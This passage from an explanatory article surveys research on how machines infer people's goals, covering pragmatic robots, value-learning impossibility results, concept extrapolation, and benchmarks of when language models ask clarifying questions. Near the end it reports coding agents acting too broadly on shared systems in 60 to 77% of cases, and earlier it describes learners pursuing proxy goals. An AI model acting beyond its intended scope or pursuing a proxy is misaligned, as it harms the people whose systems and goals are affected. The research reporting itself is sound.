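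A pragmatic robot avoids this by imagining a person who expects a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose each correct block earns a point, each wrong one loses a point, *b* is 20%, and the imagined robot has a β of 1. This robot would add another side block 34% of the time after a side block, and another block on top 12% of the time after a block on top. The person can then expect the following points.

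| Person's move | If they want the low shape | If they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape should start on top, because a side block would give the robot some evidence for the low shape. So a pragmatic robot can treat a side block as a sign of the low shape, whatever its prior was. It then adds its own block at the side to complete the low shape. This makes the robot corrigible, meaning the person can correct its initial belief.

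The escape works only if each goal has an action that is best for that goal and no other, once the person takes the robot's reaction into account, and choosing this action must not make the result worse. Starting on top meets the second condition, since the side block can be added afterwards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games of this kind, one round of anticipation gives both players their best strategies. The proof also assumes that people almost never choose the worse action. If people who wanted the tall shape still started at the side one time in ten, a robot that gave the low shape a prior of 20% would become 71% sure of it after seeing a start at the side, which is enough for it to build the low shape. With a prior of 5%, it would reach only 34% and would still build the wrong shape.

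Their algorithm checks whether a game meets the conditions and solves it quickly if it does. They tested it only by calculation on these two shapes, without human participants, and left games in which one action suits several goals for future work. Such games are probably common outside the laboratory. For example, a manager could delete a paragraph from a report for many reasons.

### When the person is not teaching

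Someone who wants the tall shape and simply builds it will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then be certain that they want the low one. Suppose people want the low shape 20% of the time, as the robot assumes. The pair will build the right shape this often:

| | Person who signals the goal | Person who simply builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

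Milli and Dragan rank the four combinations of human and robot, and prove that the ranking holds in any game where the two share the same payoff, though combinations can tie. From best to worst, the combinations are a pragmatic robot with a person who signals, a literal robot with a person who signals, a literal robot with a person who simply acts, and a pragmatic robot with a person who simply acts. The pragmatic robot's strategy is the best one for a person who signals, so a literal robot can't do better with that person. A literal robot does at least as well with a person who signals as with one who simply acts, because the theory assumes that people change their behaviour only if this doesn't make things worse. The literal robot's strategy is the best one for a person who simply acts, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that person. Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is therefore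 never better, and often worse, than failing to notice that they are.

They then tested both robots on the routes from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot learned significantly less from people who were only doing the task than the literal robot learned from people who were showing it. Surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were showing the task, though chance could explain that difference.

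With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, so real teachers must differ from the model. Milli and Dragan found that only 70.0% of the people who were showing fit the model of teaching better than the model of doing. When simulated teachers followed the teaching model 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so this difference cannot be the whole explanation.

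Giving the robot a more accurate model, in which people mix teaching with simply doing the task, didn't help either. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict people's actions better than another and still be worse at inferring their goals. The better predictor may be more accurate only on actions that would reveal the goal anyway, and misjudge the ambiguous ones.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control even if its assumptions about them are wrong. Their example supports this. The literal robot makes the tall shape whichever move the person chooses, while the pragmatic robot's choice of shape depends on the move, so someone who has learned how it reacts can get either shape every time. But they argue this without testing it in an experiment, and the extra control is of little use to a person who doesn't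 know that the robot is treating them as a teacher. How much the 60% in the table matters therefore depends on whether people can practise.

### People who can see the machine's guess

*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) reports a study in which 30 participants tried to convey regular expressions, which are patterns that text can match, to a computer by typing example strings of zeros and ones. The computer showed its best guess after each example. One version of the program picked at random among the patterns that fitted the examples. The other, pragmatic version picked the pattern that a helpful person would most likely have illustrated with those examples.

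When participants could give only strings that matched the pattern, they succeeded in 57 of 60 tasks with the pragmatic version and 29 of 60 with the other version. When they could also give strings that did not match, they almost always succeeded with both. The pragmatic version needed a median of two examples, and the other version needed five. Participants found it hard to think of strings that did not match, so a machine that can learn without them saves people effort.

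The comparison probably overstates how much the machine gains by assuming that a teacher chose the examples. The strings 0000 and 0010 fit both "anything that ends in zero" and "any string at all". A helpful person who meant any string would probably have included one that ended in 1. But the size principle also favours the narrower pattern, without any reasoning about teachers, and the version that picked at random ignored size. A third version that used only the size principle would have shown how much the reasoning about teachers adds.

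The result still contrasts with Milli and Dragan's. Feedback may explain the difference, since participants could notice a wrong guess and add an example to correct it. Another possible reason is that their only task was to communicate, while the people crossing coloured tiles also earned points for their own route. People often have feedback and a single goal of communicating when they give instructions to software, but less often when a machine observes them working.

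The pragmatic version chose among only 350 patterns, because it had to compare every pattern with every possible string. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru and Fried (2023) avoided this by having two neural networks play games as teacher and learner. They used pragmatic reasoning to select informative examples from these games and trained the learner on them. This learner did 23 percentage points better than one trained without the selection, and as well as one trained on examples that people had chosen to be helpful.

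### Teachers and learners that are both machines

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained simulated robot arms to teach each other 35 ways of arranging three blocks. Suppose a red and a green block are close together and a teacher wants to show "blue next to green". If it moves the blue block to the green one, blue may end up next to red as well. A better teacher avoids this by moving the green block to the blue one.

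To produce such teachers, they gave the teaching arm an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its own movements. In situations where two goals were easy to confuse, this reduced the share of ambiguous demonstrations from 64% to 9%. Some learners received the same kind of extra reward for their own movements, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues called these learners pragmatic. After 100 demonstrations of each goal, the learners identified the teacher's goal this often:

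| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 31% | 61% |
| Teacher trained to be clear | 50% | 69% |

With 1,000 demonstrations of each goal, the best pair reached 85% and the worst 75%, so clear teaching mattered most when examples were few.

The pragmatic learner did better even with an ordinary teacher. This seems to contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, but "pragmatic" has a weaker meaning here. The learner had practised linking movements to goals, and never assumed that the teacher chose movements to be informative. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right, which someone going about their own work would not do.

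### Whether language models think about the learner

Language models may have learned some of this reasoning from text, without anyone building it in. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models released in 2025 or earlier. Each model saw a network of paths with rewards along them, and the route a student had taken. The student knew only some of the paths, and the model could reveal one more.

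A good teacher can infer what a student doesn't know from the path the student takes, because the student would have taken a better path if they had known of one. When people are asked to teach a student by revealing paths to rewards, some reason this way, while others use shortcuts such as revealing a path between two large rewards. Most language models made choices that best matched those of teachers who reason about the student, and their scores were close to those of an ideal teacher.

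Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could have learned a sophisticated shortcut that leads to the same choices. One result gives some support to this concern. Asking people to mark three paths that the student probably didn't know improves their teaching, even later when they are no longer asked to do it. The language models also marked sensible paths, but this did not reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse. They may have handled the marking as a task separate from teaching.

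A model needs to reason well as a learner if it is to learn someone's goals from them. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes a test of part of this skill. After the model translates something, a teacher either deliberately corrects the translation or accidentally lets the model see the teacher's own translation. The test compares how much the model revises its answer in each case.

### Telling values from mistakes

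Literal and pragmatic robots both assume something about how people turn goals into actions. A machine might instead try to learn this from behaviour, along with the goals themselves. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone cannot determine either, even if the machine has a full description of what the person would do in every situation.

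A person can be modelled as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The machine observes only the actions. Someone who buys cigarettes every day but wants to stop may act exactly like someone who wants to smoke. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could be one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

Learners usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. Three of the simplest explanations of any behaviour are useless:

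| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They act this way regardless |
| To do exactly what they do at each moment | They always pick the best immediate action |
| To avoid exactly what they do at each moment | They always pick the worst immediate action |

Each adds only a few lines to a program that describes the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation would have to add much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine.

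Any realistic explanation of a person's behaviour has an equally simple opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of what we think they want and gets every decision backwards. The two explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them. A machine that adopted the wrong one would do all it could to bring about the opposite of what the person wants.

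The proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward are short, as they are in ordinary languages. The claim that realistic explanations are complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that even one person may change their mind when the question is worded differently. The reversed reward remains a problem even if the conjecture is false.

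People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. One such assumption could be that a demonstrator is trying to be understood. This would rule out the possibility that the demonstrator wants nothing, but behaviour alone could never confirm it, since someone who consistently taught the opposite of what they wanted would give the same demonstrations as a sincere teacher with the opposite wishes. A language model can learn from human writing how people usually tell a wish from a mistake, and developers could use those judgements as the standard. Developers would be choosing to trust the judgements, because no amount of observing people could show that they are right.

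## Keeping several readings open and asking which is meant

A machine that can't tell which of two goals someone has can keep both as candidates until they call for different actions, and then ask the person or do something acceptable under either. An employee given three short, formal reports to imitate can likewise check with the manager before writing a long one.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists inductive ambiguity identification among eight research problems in AI alignment. The problem is how to build a system that recognises when its training examples leave a new case undecided, and consults a human only then.

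### The tank classifier

The usual illustration is a story, probably untrue, about the US Army training a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the story, the network did well only because all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so it had learned to measure brightness. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that contradict one another about the weather, the tanks and what the network had learned, and suggests that they grew out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

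A person looking at such pictures might notice that the labels could refer to tanks or to the weather, and ask which was meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work, contrasts this with programs that choose which examples a person should label next. Many programs can do this, but they may ask only about borderline cases of the concept they already have. A network that had learned to classify by brightness might show its user random patterns of medium brightness. The user, with no idea what was going on, would say that none was a tank. The network would then conclude that tanks are very bright, and so find the exact boundary of a concept the user never meant.

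Taylor and colleagues describe a KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner, which does compare rival concepts. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives an answer only when they all agree. Otherwise it reports that it doesn't know, and a person supplies the answer. Suppose the candidates for "fep" are "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal". After seeing Max, a Dalmatian, the learner will accept another Dalmatian but ask about a poodle or a cat. If people answer correctly, each answer rules out at least one candidate, so the learner never needs more than two questions.

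The guarantee holds only if the right meaning is among the candidates. If "fep" is Max's name, all three candidates wrongly include the second Dalmatian, so the learner will accept that dog as a "fep" without asking. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient learners of this kind exist only for simple sets of hypotheses.

The Bayesian learner in the earlier example also keeps several meanings open, but it always gives an answer. After one Dalmatian, it gives the poodle a 64% chance of being a fep. Children's answers are also graded, at least as a group, since those in Xu and Tenenbaum's third experiment accepted 40% of the basic-level matches after one example. This doesn't show that any one child was unsure, or would have asked if given the chance. But a child can guess with little risk, because using a word wrongly does little harm and somebody may correct it. If a machine deletes files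 on a 64% chance that this is what the user wants, the correction may come too late to save them.

### Finding a second reading

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI have tried to automatically generate alternative readings for a learner to compare. They use the term "concept extrapolation" for safely extending a concept or goal beyond the conditions in which it was defined.

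Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, deliberately recreated the tank story. They trained a network on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. It separated these perfectly, but failed on new, unlabelled pictures in which brightness was a less reliable clue. Their algorithm then found a second feature that could also explain the original labels, and built a classifier from it. To find out what each classifier had learned, they looked at the pictures on which the two disagreed most. The two most extreme pictures were enough to show that the second classifier detected tanks. They illustrate this result with pictures but give no accuracy figures.

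In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explains that the training examples fit too many readings to list, but the unlabelled pictures show which differences between readings matter. Suppose every training picture shows one digit above another, either two zeros labelled "zero" or two ones labelled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of a zero. If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, the learner needs to know whether the top or the bottom digit determines the label. If they mix the left and right halves of digits, it needs to know which half does.

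In *CoinRun*, Armstrong and colleagues applied their algorithm, ACE, to the game in which networks learn to go right instead of getting the coin. It worked in four steps:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, which showed it which situations brought a reward.
2. It explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right and receiving no information about rewards.
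3. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two reward functions that could explain the training rewards. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. The agent either pursued the average of the two or showed a person one high-scoring image for each and asked which was right. After getting an answer, it trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

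The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 other levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

A single answer therefore helped substantially, though the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Extra practice in the new levels might explain some of the gain, but probably not much, because the original training lasted 200 million steps, and in one level the ACE agent turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent ignored. The bigger limitation is that the results come from the company that developed the algorithm, which is proprietary. Outsiders can't tell from the paper how ACE finds the second reward function, or how often it would find the right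 one in a more complex game.

The regret-based training described earlier needs a reliable reward in the cases that separate the goals, while ACE only needs to encounter such cases and get an answer about them. If none appears before the system is in use, neither method can separate the goals in training, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions may then be necessary. The system would have to notice the disagreement between the goals during use.

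### Acting before the answer comes

When nobody is available to answer, a system can look for an action that does reasonably well under every reading. Maximizing the average reward, as the third agent in the table did, doesn't always achieve this. Suppose a robot has ten hours and two equally likely goals, one worth one point per hour and the other worth two. To get the highest average, it should spend all ten hours on the second goal. In the interview, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the rewards instead, so that each extra point counts for less. The robot should then spend five hours on each goal.

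This works when the goals compete only for time or resources, but Armstrong accepts that it fails when they are opposed. If one reading is the exact reverse of the other, the average reward is zero whatever the machine does. The interviewer's example is someone who wants a high bank balance, but might want a low one once the chain of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length. Armstrong replies that a learner should ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour suggests it. That seems right, but it is another inductive bias that the learner can't get from the examples. Ignoring sudden reversals also doesn't rule out the reversed goal in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which fits everything the person does.

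### When there is no intention to recover

Asking which reading is meant helps only if the person has an answer. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) discusses concepts that stop working when the world changes. People used to define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain occurred together. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing several deaths. The paper uses the term "model splintering" for cases like this, where features that used to occur together no longer do, so a concept that relied on them no longer clearly applies.

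Sometimes a concept has one natural successor. A car in a new colour is still a car, and physicists could carry the concept of energy into relativity. A concept can also have several successors. Armstrong's example is temperature, which became both a precise quantity in physics and how hot something feels. The ancient Greek elements, such as air and fire, have no real successors in modern physics, though the interviewer points out that people still use the words for much the same everyday things.

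A doctor who taught the word "death" before heart surgery existed probably had no opinion about patients whose hearts stop for an hour. If so, a learner could not work out whether the word covers them by inferring what the doctor meant. People had to decide, and they will have to decide again when a machine meets such a case, because it cannot infer an intention they never had.

The decision may even go against the original intention. One of Armstrong's favourite examples of successful extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the phrase's writers did not intend. So for moral concepts, it matters whether the machine asks, whom it asks and when.

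### Choosing the question

Suppose the employee with the three short, formal reports thinks the manager is equally likely to care only about length or only about tone. The employee can show the manager one draft. The manager accepts 95% of the drafts that meet the standard and 5% of those that don't. If the standard is length, a medium-length draft is borderline and has a 50% chance of acceptance.

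| Draft | Accepted if length matters | Accepted if tone matters | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and formal | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Medium and formal | 50% | 95% | 0.21 bits |
| Long and formal | 5% | 95% | 0.71 bits |

One bit is enough to settle an even choice between two readings. The expected information is:

$$\text{information} = H(p) - \sum_{h} p(h)\, H(p_h), \qquad H(x) = -x \log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2 (1-x)$$

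Here *p*ₕ is the chance of a "yes" if reading *h* is right, and *p* is the average of these chances, weighted by each reading's probability. *H* measures uncertainty about the answer. The first term is the learner's uncertainty before asking, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the right reading. For the long draft, this gives 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

If the manager accepts the long draft, the employee can be 95% sure that tone is what matters. If the manager accepts the medium draft, the employee can be only 66% sure. This supports Arbital's warning about borderline cases, since the medium draft mostly tests where "short" ends. A question is also not necessarily useful just because its answer is hard to predict. If the manager chose cover colours by tossing a coin, the employee could not predict the answer to a question about the cover, but the answer would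 reveal nothing about length or tone.

A child who is unsure whether "fep" means "Dalmatian" or "dog" could point at a poodle and ask, "Fep?" The answer could also show that the child's meaning is too narrow, a mistake that correction tends to miss. The more general question "What's that?" gets the child a name for the thing but doesn't tell the child what else the name covers.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, used the same measure to study a version of the game Battleship. A player looking for hidden ships could fire at a square or ask a partner a yes-or-no question. If the partner makes mistakes at a fixed rate, the most informative question is one that is equally likely to get a "yes" or a "no". Language models often asked less informative questions, and 14.6% of GPT-4o's and 18.5% of those from Llama-4-Scout, a weaker model, could not have told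 them anything new. Such questions almost disappeared when a model proposed several and asked the one with the most expected information. Together with similar methods for choosing where to fire and when to ask, this raised Llama-4-Scout's win rate against humans from 8% to 82%. The human players were 42 adults, so the comparison provides no evidence about children.

In Battleship, the program can sample possible arrangements of the ships and check what each would imply. Listing everything a person might want is much harder. *BED-LLM* (2025) represents a person's taste in films as a paragraph of text. In tests with 200 users simulated by language models, choosing questions by how much information they were expected to provide led to better recommendations than just prompting a language model to ask questions. But real people's tastes may be harder to describe in a paragraph.

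A question can also reveal something about a person without being useful, so *VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions about someone's values by how well the answers should predict that person's responses to other questions. It stops asking when the best remaining question would provide only a small fraction of the information available at the start.

### Whether language models ask

A system may recognise that a request is ambiguous and still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave 1,000 questions to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they asked the models whether each question was ambiguous, most did fairly well, often recognising 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply posed the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia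 passages made them ask even less.

The gap is real, but the first figure probably overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity. Most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would have scored 100% on the ambiguous ones. The models also identified different kinds of ambiguity than people did. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. People often gave this sort of reason for calling a question ambiguous. The models did so much less often and were more likely to point out that several people or things shared a name. This resembles the difference between finding what a word refers to and finding how broadly it applies, and the models tended to miss the second.

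*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tested models on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed, made vague or contradicted. The models could ask a simulated human about these details. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the details, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. On the programming tasks, its rate fell from 69% to 9%.

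Newer models do much better. On the public ranking for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.33 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.67. The scores are unlabelled but appear to be percentages of tasks completed. Models taking the test are told that a human is available and that they should ask when they can't find something out, so a high score doesn't show that a model would ask without being told to.

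The software around a model also affects how often it asks. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the same model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs with one coding tool and 10.5% with another. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions to ask raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but raised Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. Both tools ran models that developers have since replaced.

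Models can also learn to ask better questions. When Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for finding the missing details without asking irrelevant questions, it became better at asking and completed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. Models may therefore have been reluctant to ask largely because developers had usually rewarded them for answering.

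### When a question is worth asking

Answering questions takes time, so a system that asks about everything isn't much help. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models this as a trade-off between learning what users want and bothering them with questions. Suppose a wrong guess would waste an hour of an employee's time, and a question would take five minutes of the manager's. If two readings are equally likely, guessing wastes half an hour on average, so the employee should ask. If one is 95% likely, guessing wastes only three minutes on average, so the employee should guess.

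An agent has more reason to ask which reading is meant when a mistake could take down a company's servers. Yet in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the agents hardly became more careful as the possible damage grew. On systems that many services share, their rate of acting too broadly reached 60 to 77%.

The measure that Trinh and colleagues used penalises both silence and excessive questions. It combines the share of questions that were relevant (precision) with the share of missing details that the model asked about (recall):

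$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that asks 50 questions and finds four of five missing details has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. In the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the missing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but it also asked nearly two irrelevant questions for every relevant one.

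A system often can't see an ambiguity until it has started the task, so it can't ask everything at the start, even though that would save interruptions. An employee may discover only halfway through a report that two departments count sales differently. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A system also won't ask about a reading it never generates, however easy it is to ask.

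The answers can be unreliable too. Trinh and colleagues recorded a single correct answer in advance for every missing detail in their test, so the test didn't measure how well models cope with people who haven't made up their minds. A manager who has never considered long reports may say "keep it short" just to get back to work, and the employee may follow that as a rule for years. The people in Hall and colleagues' experiment who argued for the reverse of their own survey answers might also approve whichever reading a machine suggested. A system could reduce this risk by describing the consequences of each reading and treating the answer as provisional until the person has seen the result.
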